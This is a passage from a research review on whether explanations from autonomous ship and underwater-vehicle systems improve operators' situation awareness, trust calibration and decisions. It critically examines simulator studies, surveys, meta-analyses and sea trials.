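On six scales from 0 to 10, the officers were positive about the explanations overall, how well they conveyed the system's reasoning, and having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision. One likely reason is that the screen lacked things navigators are used to, such as radar plotting tools and a live camera picture.

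Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations can add to workload in simple encounters, but their evidence is thin. They inferred this from the officers' answers about how explanations affected their ability to react quickly, without using the NASA-TLX or any physiological measure. One officer had largely ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the trajectory was clear enough. Another expected explanations to shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Both comments are plausible, and the first fits the idea that a planned track is enough when the COLREGs require an obvious turn. But they are opinions, and no officer saw the same encounters without explanations.

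In the encounter with two ships ahead, three officers declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to radio the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre, one that would have broken a COLREGs rule. A rating scale would miss this reason. Nothing suggests that the officers had misunderstood the system. The planner could not consider their option because none of its seven costs reflects an agreement reached by radio. An explanation based on those costs could only show that the proposal complied with the rules or kept a safer distance. The officer who accepted might have understood the system no better than the three who declined, so the number of acceptances is a poor measure of whether the explanation worked.

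Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One saw little point in alternatives that reduce speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they must. Another thought comparisons would be more valuable on large ships, where the slow response makes a poor choice harder to undo. The simulated vessel, an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, was very different from a large cargo ship.

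### Pilots with four tasks at once

Vogl and colleagues tested transparency on much busier people. Their aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours and worked at a desktop simulation of cockpit duties. They had to respond to warning lights, keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick, retune the radio when they heard their call sign, and pump fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks. When the estimate exceeded a limit, automation could take over one task, which it performed at about 80 to 85 per cent.

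Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks, which combined the presence or absence of an extra panel with voluntary or forced handoffs. The panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the automation would step in, and let the aviator adjust the automation's decisions to some extent. In the voluntary condition, a coloured switch indicated a suggested change, which the aviator could ignore. In the forced condition, the software switched tasks back and forth by itself.

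| Average score | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

In their summary, Vogl and colleagues warn against transparency and recommend leaving the panel out by default. They write that it increased workload and reduced multitasking efficiency, and that aviators without it had better comprehension and projection. Their averages support only the claim about comprehension. Projection was much better with the panel, a statistically significant difference. NASA-TLX scores were practically the same with and without it (p = 0.765), as were the ratings during the task. Multitasking efficiency averaged about 0.63 without the panel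 and 0.80 with it.

Swapped labels on the columns with and without the panel would not fully explain the conflict, because correcting them would make the projection scores fit the summary but the comprehension scores contradict it. The conflict may come from how Vogl and colleagues combined their measures. They used a statistical technique to condense ten workload measures into seven components that have no natural direction. The overall test on these components was significant, but such a test can show only that the conditions differed, not which one was harder. They also reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which makes it easy to read an improvement as a decline. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak support for hiding information from operators.

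The handoff results are clearer. Comprehension was better when aviators decided for themselves whether to hand over a task, by 0.15 without the panel and 0.25 with it. This may be partly because one question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people remember a handoff they made themselves better than an automatic one. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because deciding took attention away from the lights and gauges.

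The projection questions have a similar weakness. One was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, and a correct answer to that is little evidence that a pilot can foresee a fuel shortage. Still, the size of the gain in the forced condition, from 0.21 to 0.72, suggests that information about what the automation will do next may matter most to someone who has no say in it. An operator ashore is often in that position, because a ship's software may begin a turn without waiting for approval.

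### Task, traffic and time

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different jobs. Van de Merwe's navigators only had to interpret the system, so additional information competed for their attention only with other information about the same encounter. The aviators already had four tasks, and a panel about the automation gave them a fifth thing to look at. In a remote operations centre, an operator supervising one ferry in a quiet harbour is closer to the navigators' situation, while one supervising three vessels and answering the telephone is closer to the aviators'.

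Explanations are most useful in encounters with several ships, but those encounters also leave less time to read them. With one ship ahead, the track is usually enough, and an explanation only adds reading. With several ships, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency protected understanding, and one of the four officers made the same point without being prompted by a score. Suppose that reading the reason takes an extra ten seconds. The delay is negligible if the manoeuvre is four minutes away, but it takes up a quarter of the time if the operator has only 40 seconds to judge the proposal.

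One solution is to show the reason before the turn begins, as Jose and colleagues did, but the officers in their study disagreed about when it should appear.

### Explanations on demand

Jose and colleagues and Vogl and colleagues both suggest giving explanations on request. This would suit the officer who ignored the reason given for an obvious turn and the three who wanted to choose their own comparison, and it would keep the screen clear for busy operators. But neither group tested it. The officers always saw the explanations, and the aviators' panel was either present for the whole block or absent.

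An operator has to know when to ask for an explanation, and sometimes the display makes this obvious. The two-ship route that surprised the students in Madsen's earlier study would prompt most navigators to ask why, because the mismatch is visible on the chart. So would a turn to port where the rules suggest starboard.

Other errors give the operator no reason to ask for an explanation. A turn to avoid a false echo looks ordinary, and a track that doesn't account for a boat the radar has missed may look ordinary too. Operators with a wrong picture of the situation are often confident in it, so the people who most need the information would be the least likely to request it. The system can therefore give reasons for a manoeuvre only on request, but it has to warn the operator without being asked when only one sensor has detected the target.

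Asking for an explanation also takes time. When three vessels need attention, opening a menu and choosing an alternative could take longer than reading one short line. An intermediate design would show the reason automatically when several ships influence the manoeuvre or when the manoeuvre differs from what a navigator would expect under the COLREGs. Otherwise, the navigator could open it with one action. This is only a proposal, but researchers could compare it with explanations that are always shown, available on request, or absent. They would need to record which navigators asked for an explanation and which should have asked but didn't.

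### What the simulator leaves out

All these results come from simulated traffic or simulated cockpit tasks, and each set-up removed something that matters at sea. In Jose's study, the researchers reminded officers that the situation was urgent, but the officers could pause and rewind the video. This gave them time to read everything, so the study cannot show whether officers could use the explanations in real time.

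The officers' decisions also had no consequences. An officer who declined the proposal wrote one word on a sheet of paper. At sea, the same officer would have had to take over, radio two ships that might not answer, agree on a plan with them, and steer, all before the ships came too close. Under those conditions, some who declined on paper might accept, and others might decline more readily because they would be responsible for a mistake. The aviators had more to do, but they sat at a stationary desk for ten minutes at a time. An operator's watch lasts for hours and is mostly uneventful, whereas participants in an experiment know that something will happen soon.

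Novelty probably makes the explanations look better than they are. Jose and colleagues caution that the officers' favourable ratings may partly reflect the appeal of something new, which usually fades. Novelty could also raise awareness scores, since people study an unfamiliar panel more closely than one they have seen on 200 watches.

A trial on the water would remove most of these objections, but researchers could not use the main method of measuring awareness, which is to pause the scenario, blank the operator's screen and ask questions such as which ship must give way. They would have to ask while the traffic keeps moving, which distracts the operator from it, or infer awareness from where the operator looks and how early the operator acts.

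## Do explanations lead operators to rely on the system correctly?

An operator who understands a proposed turn still has to decide whether to let it go ahead. This decision is the fourth step from a good explanation to a safer voyage. It involves trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is the operator's belief that the collision-avoidance system will do its job. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting a proposed manoeuvre or not intervening while the software turns the ship, and it is appropriate only when the system is right.

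An operator can distrust the software and still accept its course change because another vessel needs attention. If the ship manoeuvres without waiting for approval, an operator may rely on the software by doing nothing, and a log can't show whether they agreed with the course change or never noticed it.

Increased trust alone is not evidence of safety, because a trust questionnaire can't show whether operators are accepting more good manoeuvres, more bad ones, or both.

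### The accuracy of operator and system together

Four quantities determine how often the operator and the system together reach a sound decision. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right, a the share of right advice the operator accepts, b the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, and h the operator's own accuracy after rejecting advice. Then:

joint accuracy = p·a + p(1 − a)h + (1 − p)(1 − b)h

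The first term covers cases where the operator accepts correct advice. The other two cover cases where the operator rejects advice, whether correct or wrong, and chooses a sound manoeuvre instead. Accepting wrong advice adds nothing to the sum.

In a hypothetical example, the system's advice is right 95 per cent of the time, and operators who reject it choose a sound manoeuvre 80 per cent of the time. An explanation makes operators accept more of the advice, both right and wrong.

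| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Joint accuracy | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Failures after right advice, share of all cases | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Failures after wrong advice, share of all cases | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The explanation raises accuracy, but operators catch fewer of the system's mistakes. In 10,000 encounters, failures after wrong advice would rise from 260 to 340, while failures after right advice would fall from 190 to 38.

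Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the failures are. An operator who rejects a good turn and picks a worse one is watching the ship and may correct the mistake. A bad turn the operator has approved may go unnoticed for longer. With these figures, the explanation does more harm than good if failures after wrong advice are on average more than 1.9 times as serious as failures after right advice.

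The explanation would lower joint accuracy if the acceptance rates stayed the same but the system were right less than about 91 per cent of the time. An explanation that raises joint accuracy in a test in easy traffic could therefore lower it in fog. The formula also probably overestimates joint accuracy when the advice is wrong. It treats operators as equally accurate after rejecting correct or wrong advice, but encounters that defeat the software are often difficult for people as well.

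### A confidence score beside the advice

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. It includes a fuller account of the confidence-score experiment mentioned earlier, so it does not add independent evidence. Fifty-six psychology students steered a simulated ship past one other vessel in each of 40 short online encounters. An aid recommended a turn in 32 of them, and eight of those recommendations were wrong. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

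| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn advice accepted | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong turn advice accepted | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| Average trust rating, out of 10 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The score was meant to help students tell good advice from bad, but the gap between the two acceptance rates was 23 percentage points without it and 16 with it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the score's effect on wrong acceptances between an 8-point fall and a 26-point rise. The experiment therefore showed no benefit, but it was too small to rule out considerable harm.

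The confidence score's narrow range may have made it hard to use. In the most difficult encounters, the aid was wrong 41 per cent of the time and its score was 65 to 69 per cent. In the easiest, it was never wrong and its score was 75 to 80 per cent. Students had to infer this large difference in accuracy from a difference of about ten points in the score.

Students were nonetheless more cautious when the aid was less reliable. Across both groups, acceptance fell from 80.6 per cent in the easiest encounters to 64.3 per cent in the hardest. The students received points after every encounter, and Pharmer and colleagues think this feedback taught them that the aid made more mistakes in difficult traffic.

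The experiment is a weaker test of dangerous advice than it appears. The researchers defined the right turn by combining passing distance, deviation from course and compliance with the rules. Unless the figures are mislabelled, students who accepted wrong advice passed further from the other ship on average (about 57 pixels) than those who rejected it (about 21 pixels).

In the paper's other experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the collision regulations into account. When it correctly advised turning left, against the usual rule, they accepted the advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. They also accepted wrong advice less often, 68 per cent of the time compared with 85 per cent. Both differences are consistent with appropriate reliance, but the aid had changed as well as the instructions, so the explanation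 may not have caused them. Pharmer and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether safety improved.

Explanations sometimes don't help because they tell people what they can already work out. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify a hostile ship in a simulation. Their response times showed that they had processed the extra information about the software's reasoning, but it did not make them more accurate. Participants who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, so an explanation describing that behaviour told them little they didn't know.

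### Reasons and complacency

A land simulation provides better evidence that giving reasons can help. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) had 60 people recruited through a university supervise a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats. Software suggested 18 route changes over three missions. Six were wrong because the software lacked newer information that participants had received from their commander. Wright treated accepting these six as a sign of complacency, which means following automation without checking it properly.

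One group saw only the suggestions. A second also saw the reason for each suggestion, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information behind it was.

| Average per person | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
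| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust score | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Showing the reason for a suggestion cut acceptances of wrong suggestions by about two thirds and hardly affected responses to correct ones. Also showing the age of the information undid most of that gain. Both changes were statistically significant, but the number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

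Trust was lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and highest in the group that also saw the age of the information. The difference in trust between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the comparison across all three groups was not. A company that chose the display with the highest trust score would therefore have passed over the one whose users accepted the fewest wrong suggestions.

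Wright concludes that ambiguous information encouraged complacency. Participants may instead have thought about the age of a report and misjudged what it meant. Their wrong acceptances took an average of 7.9 seconds when they saw the age and 6.1 seconds when they saw only the reason. The difference was not significant, but there is no sign here that they paid less attention. Either interpretation is a reason not to add a detail such as the age of a radar contact to a ship's display without telling the operator how to interpret it.

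In a second experiment with 60 other people, the map showed hazards on both the current and the proposed route. Participants who saw no reasons accepted an average of only 1.00 of the six wrong suggestions, compared with 0.90 with a reason and 1.50 with the additional detail. These differences were not significant. Participants also trusted the software less than those in the first experiment did. Being able to check the alternative route seems to have helped more than being told why the software preferred it, although this comparison is between separate experiments. This adds to the case for showing ship operators which sensors have detected a target.

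The software in both experiments was wrong far more often than an approved navigation system should be. A quarter of the turn recommendations in Pharmer's experiment were wrong, as were a third of the route suggestions in Wright's. Such frequent errors give people good reason to stay alert. An operator who has watched 200 sound manoeuvres in a row may accept the next one more readily, so the acceptance rates for wrong advice in these experiments are probably lower than they would be in routine service.

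### A survey of 66 seafarers

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports the results of a survey that Jirak and colleagues described in a 2025 plan. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. As planned, respondents judged still images before seeing an assistant's decision. The images depicted a simple encounter and a crowded one, and the assistant showed how much speed and rudder had influenced each decision.

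The researchers prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and all of them were correct, so the survey cannot show whether seafarers would reject wrong advice. Studies of clinicians have tested this using deliberately biased models.

Trust did not differ significantly between the simple and crowded encounters (p = 0.936). This is weak evidence about how explanations affect trust, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after seeing the explanations. Most disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. They had generally assessed the encounters correctly on their own, so they had little reason to change their minds.

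The questionnaire about explanations had a more basic problem, which is that its questions may not all measure the same thing. Jirak and colleagues checked its consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely people's answers to different questions go together. A value near 1 means the questions probably measure the same thing, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. The trust questionnaire scored 0.91 and 0.94 in the two encounters, but the explanation questionnaire scored only 0.63 and 0.61. Further analysis split its eight questions into three factors.

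This is unsurprising, because some questions asked whether the output was easy to understand or distracting, while others asked whether participants would follow the assistant or had changed their plans. A seafarer can reject a manoeuvre precisely because they understand the explanation, so the sum of the answers has no clear meaning.

Participants also got a lower score if they agreed that they would override the assistant when their own view differed, although that willingness prevents accidents when the system is faulty. The researchers reversed the scoring of this question and one about predictability after seeing that the answers correlated negatively with the rest. Reversing such questions normally raises alpha, but the values were still low.

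Trust predicts behaviour only moderately, so a consistent questionnaire would not solve the problem. In Pharmer's experiments, the correlation between trust and acceptance ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, which means trust accounted for 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in acceptance. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across studies between people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it.

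Questionnaires are still useful for learning what worries users. The seafarers worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers who would stop judging traffic for themselves. These concerns are worth testing, but researchers can only tell whether an explanation makes any of these problems better or worse by observing operators' decisions.

### Results across many experiments

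*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI support did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to these results.

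The relative skill of people and software mattered more. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the software 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the software again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. An operator who has lost the camera picture and never saw the traffic develop may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews, with little knowledge to check the software's reasons against.

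The finding about explanations mostly compares separate studies, which also differed in other ways. It is also an average over very different tasks, so helpful and harmful explanations could cancel out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) looked for this pattern in the same experiments by separating those that told participants the correct answer after each case from those that did not.

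With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. This estimate comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

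A 2023 meta-analysis of automation transparency by Sargent and colleagues is more favourable. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency improved accuracy and made people depend more on the automation. Pharmer and colleagues call the gain in accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. As the invented example shows, people who depend more on a system that is usually right can become more accurate overall even as they miss more of its errors. Studies that report an average gain therefore also have to give a separate figure for the cases in which the automation failed.

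### Feedback and deciding first

Feedback is a promising remedy, but operators at sea seldom get useful feedback. If an operator stops a turn, nobody finds out how it would have ended. If the operator approves a poor turn and the other ship moves away, the result looks like a success. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. A simulator can provide better feedback by replaying the same encounter with each manoeuvre and showing the operator when the software's reason was misleading.

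Another proposed remedy is to make operators decide before they see the advice. They can then compare their chosen manoeuvre with the software's and look more closely if the two differ. But they might also stick to a poor first choice when the software is right, so a test would need to count both how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. All the seafarers in Jirak's survey decided first, so the survey can't show whether doing so helped.

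Choosing a manoeuvre independently first could also use up most of the 40 seconds or so that an operator may have to judge a proposal. If the software starts the turn without approval, the operator has no chance to decide first. The method is better suited to training and to encounters that the system detects several minutes ahead.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which participants receive information in stages, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In a ship-simulator version, navigators would choose a manoeuvre, see the system's planned track and choose again, then read the explanation and make a final choice. Any change after reading the explanation would be due to the explanation itself or to the extra time for thought. Researchers could distinguish the two with a comparison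 group that got the same time but no explanation. If some of the planned tracks were wrong, researchers could also count how often the explanation led navigators to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a sound decision.

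## Explanations tested on the water

Explanations from a vessel may have to reach an operator who is busy with other work over a slow or unreliable data link. Researchers have generated explanations for real vessels in Scottish waters, on a river in Boston and in Trondheim harbour. They mostly reported whether the software worked. People used some of these systems to supervise a vessel, but the researchers did not report a comparison of their performance with and without explanations on the same display.

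### Asking an underwater vehicle about its mission

MIRIAM is a chat interface for underwater vehicles. Heriot-Watt University developed it with SeeByte, whose autonomy software also ran on the vessels in the river trial. Radio hardly works under water, so these vehicles operate alone for long periods, and they can reorder their tasks when currents shift or a sensor finds something new. Operators follow them in SeeByte's SeeTrack software, which shows a map and a status table. MIRIAM adds a chat window where operators can ask how much of a survey is complete or when the vehicle will be back. It also reports events such as a low battery unprompted.

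In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) tested the chat with 16 people who had helped develop the original system. Each watched a recording of a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with SeeTrack on one side and the working chat on the other. The experimenter paused the recording to ask eight questions covering all three levels of situation awareness, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. After each answer, participants said whether they had found it in the chat, in SeeTrack or in both.

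They answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and they used the chat for more questions than they used SeeTrack (a median of six compared with four). Those who used the chat more scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams. Scores fell with greater use of SeeTrack, with a correlation of −0.58. These two correlations are largely the same finding, because every answer came from either the chat or SeeTrack.

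All 16 participants had the chat, so the study cannot show that the chat raised anyone's awareness. Participants could apparently look up answers while the mission was paused, which SAGAT does not allow. If so, their scores measure how well they could find information rather than how much they already knew. Finding information is still useful to an operator, and half the participants praised how easily or quickly they could do it with the chat.

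The chat in this study gave the vehicle's status but no reasons for its behaviour. One participant complained that it could report a general electric fault but not explain what that was. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe in *Explain Yourself* how they added reasons. An expert watched mission videos and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator asks "why", the software compares the tree with the information it has about the mission and lists the possible reasons, each with an estimated likelihood.

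The method works with any vehicle because it doesn't use the vehicle's steering software. The explanations come from an expert's commentary instead, so they can only be as faithful as that commentary. If the expert misunderstands why the vehicle surfaces, every operator who asks will get the same wrong explanation.

The online evaluation mentioned earlier tested this version of MIRIAM. In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues showed three mission videos to 21 specialists in underwater-vehicle software. In one, the operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. The chat gives two possible reasons, getting a satellite position or moving to a safe depth, and confirms the first when the operator asks again later. Participants who read several brief reasons rated their understanding of the vehicle's behaviour at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for several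 detailed reasons and 5.2 for a single detailed one. These are self-ratings. Every group saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations were better than none.

### Six days on a sea loch

Robb, Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, connected MIRIAM to a real vehicle for the first time. The IVER-3, a 2.1-metre underwater vehicle, surveyed a small area of seabed in a Scottish sea loch. It sent its reports by sound to a small unmanned surface vessel, which relayed them by Wi-Fi to a control room ashore. During the mission, an operator there followed its progress on SeeTrack and questioned MIRIAM.

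Getting this far took six days of trials over about six weeks, and the first stages dealt only with modems and the relay. The trials then exposed two faults that had not appeared in simulation and that a fidelity score calculated from simulated missions would not have revealed. Simulated vehicles were always available over Wi-Fi, so MIRIAM's code for finding vehicles was not ready for one that it could reach only intermittently by sound. The real vehicle also used a different message format, which affected its reported position, although MIRIAM still relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly.

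Robb and colleagues call the trials a success, which is fair for an engineering test. They don't report how many missions they ran, how many operators took part or how well anyone understood the vehicle. The questions they describe are about the vehicle's state and its mission's progress. The trials therefore provide no evidence that an operator at sea asked why the vehicle did something or acted on an explanation.

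Later accounts go beyond the results of these studies. The sea-trial paper cites the simulated mission as showing that MIRIAM improves situation awareness, but that study found only a correlation. Offshore Technology, an industry news site, later reported that researchers had tried a first prototype with real underwater vehicles at Loch Linnhe, on Scotland's west coast, and that the prototype had increased situational awareness and trust. The article gives no figures and does not identify the participants.

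Loch Linnhe is a sea loch, so this may be the same trial, although Robb and colleagues do not name their loch. If it is, the published results do not support the claim, because they include no measure of awareness or trust. The article also describes MIRIAM as accepting spoken commands to move robots, presumably in a later version, since the one used on the loch only answered questions.

The same university and company later produced the surrogate decision tree that matched 99 per cent of the records from the Charles River. Gavriilidis and colleagues had planned to include an underwater vehicle in that trial, but the published accuracy comes from two surface vessels. The method's accuracy is therefore not reported for the kind of vehicle that motivated the work, one whose operator receives only fragments of data.

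### A cautious manoeuvre and the reason for it

Christensen and colleagues came closer to a field evaluation, because they showed a reason to people who then took control of a real vessel. Their system, Semantic Lookout, selects the cautious fallback manoeuvre described earlier. The system works in four steps:

1. Software takes one camera picture, marks the water in it, and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep clear of everything else.
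2. A vision-language model receives the picture with the paths numbered. It writes up to 15 words each on what it sees, why it matters and what to do.
3. The model then gives the number of a path, or zero to hold position. If the call fails or the answer is unusable, the vessel holds position.
4. The vessel follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears.

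The reason comes before the number, so it could influence the choice, but Christensen and colleagues did not test whether it does.

The researchers first tested the system offline on 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing a divers' flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real pictures. They compared 21 models and settings, all from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. GPT-5 scored each model's description from 0 to 1 against a human one, with the model's name withheld. OpenAI's models scored highest, but GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model, so its scores may be biased towards their style.

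A GPT-5 setting had the best description score, 0.87, but took 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Most models handled fires and signs well, but the best score for the divers' flag was only 0.62. Models that missed a hazard sometimes still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator could have mistaken the text for a sound assessment.

The next test compared the chosen paths with human judgement. At least 11 people looked at each scene, marked every option they found acceptable, and picked the best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them marked it. Up to three options could count as best when opinion was split.

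| How the path was chosen | Acceptable, out of 40 scenes | Among the best, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting | 27 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 15 |
| Always hold position | 18 | 15 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 | 5 |

GPT-5's lead is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 52 to 80 per cent for its acceptable choices and 35 to 65 per cent for the starboard rule. GPT-5 was also the best of 21 settings on these same scenes, so its score is probably higher than it would be on new ones.

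GPT-4.1 described the scenes nearly as well as the best model, but it chose paths no better than a rule of always holding position. Its results match that rule's exactly in both columns, so it may have held position every time. A good description did not guarantee a good choice of path, so an operator who approves a manoeuvre because the accompanying text is accurate is relying on the wrong evidence.

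A calculation for the ten fire scenes gave a clearer result. After one minute on GPT-5's chosen path, the vessel would have been 3.5 metres further from the fire on average, whereas keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. The results for GPT-5's paths ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

### Five people and a divers' flag

The researchers ran the test on milliAmpere1, a five-metre research ferry, in a sheltered basin of Trondheim harbour. They fixed a divers' flag to a blue buoy and ran the same scenario five times, each with a different participant in the remote operations centre. A researcher raised the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the control room then displayed the reasons for its choice and a map. The participant took control with the joystick and steered to the nearest dock.

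All five did so without a collision. This shows that the software, data link and joystick worked together on a real vessel, as the trial was meant to check. It is much weaker evidence of the value of the reasons, because participants already knew that an anomaly would occur and that they should take over and head for the nearest dock. The text therefore had little chance to change what they did. The only surprise was the flag, which they could see on camera.

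Christensen and colleagues used the same five runs for a separate study of the interface. They recruited the participants internally. Three had never driven a boat, and the other two had boating experience but had never steered a vessel remotely. Participants thought aloud during the runs and answered questions afterwards. The researchers grouped the comments by level of situation awareness and used no rating scales.

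Participants' comments revealed problems that an offline test would have missed. Several weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They divided their attention between a camera view with the text on one screen and a map on another, and often overlooked the indicator of how long ago the system had detected the hazard. They wanted the hazard and the planned path drawn on the camera view. They also found the text too long, and some ignored it altogether. The message reproduced in the paper has 48 words, which would take about 12 seconds to read.

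All five participants considered the system more useful than no guidance, but none had dealt with the flag without it. The finding that they were confused about who was steering is more convincing, because they had no reason to invent this. It also supports the earlier proposal that a display should always show who has control.

| Trial | Vessel | Amount of testing | Who saw the output | Measured | Not measured |
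|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish sea loch | Underwater vehicle, with a surface relay | Six days; number of missions not reported | An operator ashore | Whether messages and answers got through | Awareness, trust, decisions |
| Loch Linnhe | Underwater vehicles | Not reported | Not reported | No figures published | Unknown |
| Charles River | Two surface vessels | 1,331 records | No formal test with operators | Agreement between the tree and the vessel | Understanding, decisions |
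| Trondheim harbour | Five-metre ferry | Five runs | Five participants ashore | Whether the whole sequence worked; comments | Effect of the reasons on takeover |

### Thirty seconds at sea speed

The 30-second wait did little harm in the harbour. The system was designed on the assumption that the vessel starts from rest, and at one knot it would cover only about 15 metres in that time. Under the study plan, researchers also brought participants to the console after the vessel had begun its manoeuvre, so participants did not have to wait.

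A ship in normal operation would keep moving, travelling about 77 metres in 30 seconds at 5 knots and about 230 metres at 15 knots. It might pass the flag in that time. The path stays fixed on the chart while the model runs, but other vessels keep moving, and the system chooses only once.

An explanation may also arrive too late to help the operator decide whether to take over. Suppose the alert sounds at once, the operator needs 20 seconds to take over, and the model needs 30 seconds to produce an explanation. The explanation would then appear ten seconds after the operator had taken control. It could still confirm or correct the operator's view of the hazard.

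Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers in under ten seconds and checks the scene repeatedly. At 15 knots, a vessel still travels 77 metres in ten seconds. Even without a faster model, the vessel could start slowing down as soon as the alert sounds, if that is safe in the traffic, and the control room could show the camera picture immediately and add the text when it is ready.

### Links, faults and weather

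In a laboratory, explanation software usually has all the data it needs. In the sea loch, the acoustic modems could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second. At that rate, a 60-character sentence takes less than a twentieth of a second to send, but a one-megabyte photograph takes nearly ten minutes. An underwater vehicle can therefore send a reason much faster than the evidence for it, so the operator has to accept or reject the reason without seeing the photograph.

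The poor link to the vehicle affects where the explanation software should run. Aboard the vehicle, the software has complete data and needs to send only a short message, but each follow-up question has to cross the link. Ashore, it can answer immediately, but only from data that has already arrived. MIRIAM ran ashore, with a database that it updated from the vehicle's reports. If a vehicle reports that it is surveying and then loses contact, a chat that relies on the last report will still answer "surveying" ten minutes later.

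One remedy is to show when the system last detected the hazard, which the Trondheim participants wanted to know. But Wright's convoy experiment suggests that the age of the data alone can mislead, so the display might show "last report 10 minutes ago, may have changed course".

A lost connection can also leave the operator without an explanation. If Semantic Lookout's call to its model times out, the vessel holds position and the system notifies the control room, but the operator gets no account of the hazard. Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping to wait for a person is not always possible and can add to the danger.

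Faults at sea are often ambiguous. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) describes a case in which a program restarts, the acoustic link weakens, and the sensor that measures speed over the seabed intermittently loses its signal. Each problem is manageable, but together they make the underwater vehicle's position uncertain. The operator has to work out which came first from messages that arrive late and out of order. Celi and colleagues, who work at a NATO research centre in Italy, write that diagnosing such faults often delays sea trials more than a lack of planning software does.

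Celi and colleagues propose that language models assemble a timeline of events and rank the likely causes, while conventional software keeps control of the vehicle. A model aboard the vehicle might also select the most useful facts to send over a weak link. They argue from experience and present no trial data. They acknowledge that language models are weak at reasoning about cause and time, which building such a timeline requires. They suggest judging the models by how quickly operators find a fault, how hard they have to work and how good their decisions are. All three would be better tests than asking whether operators liked the summary.

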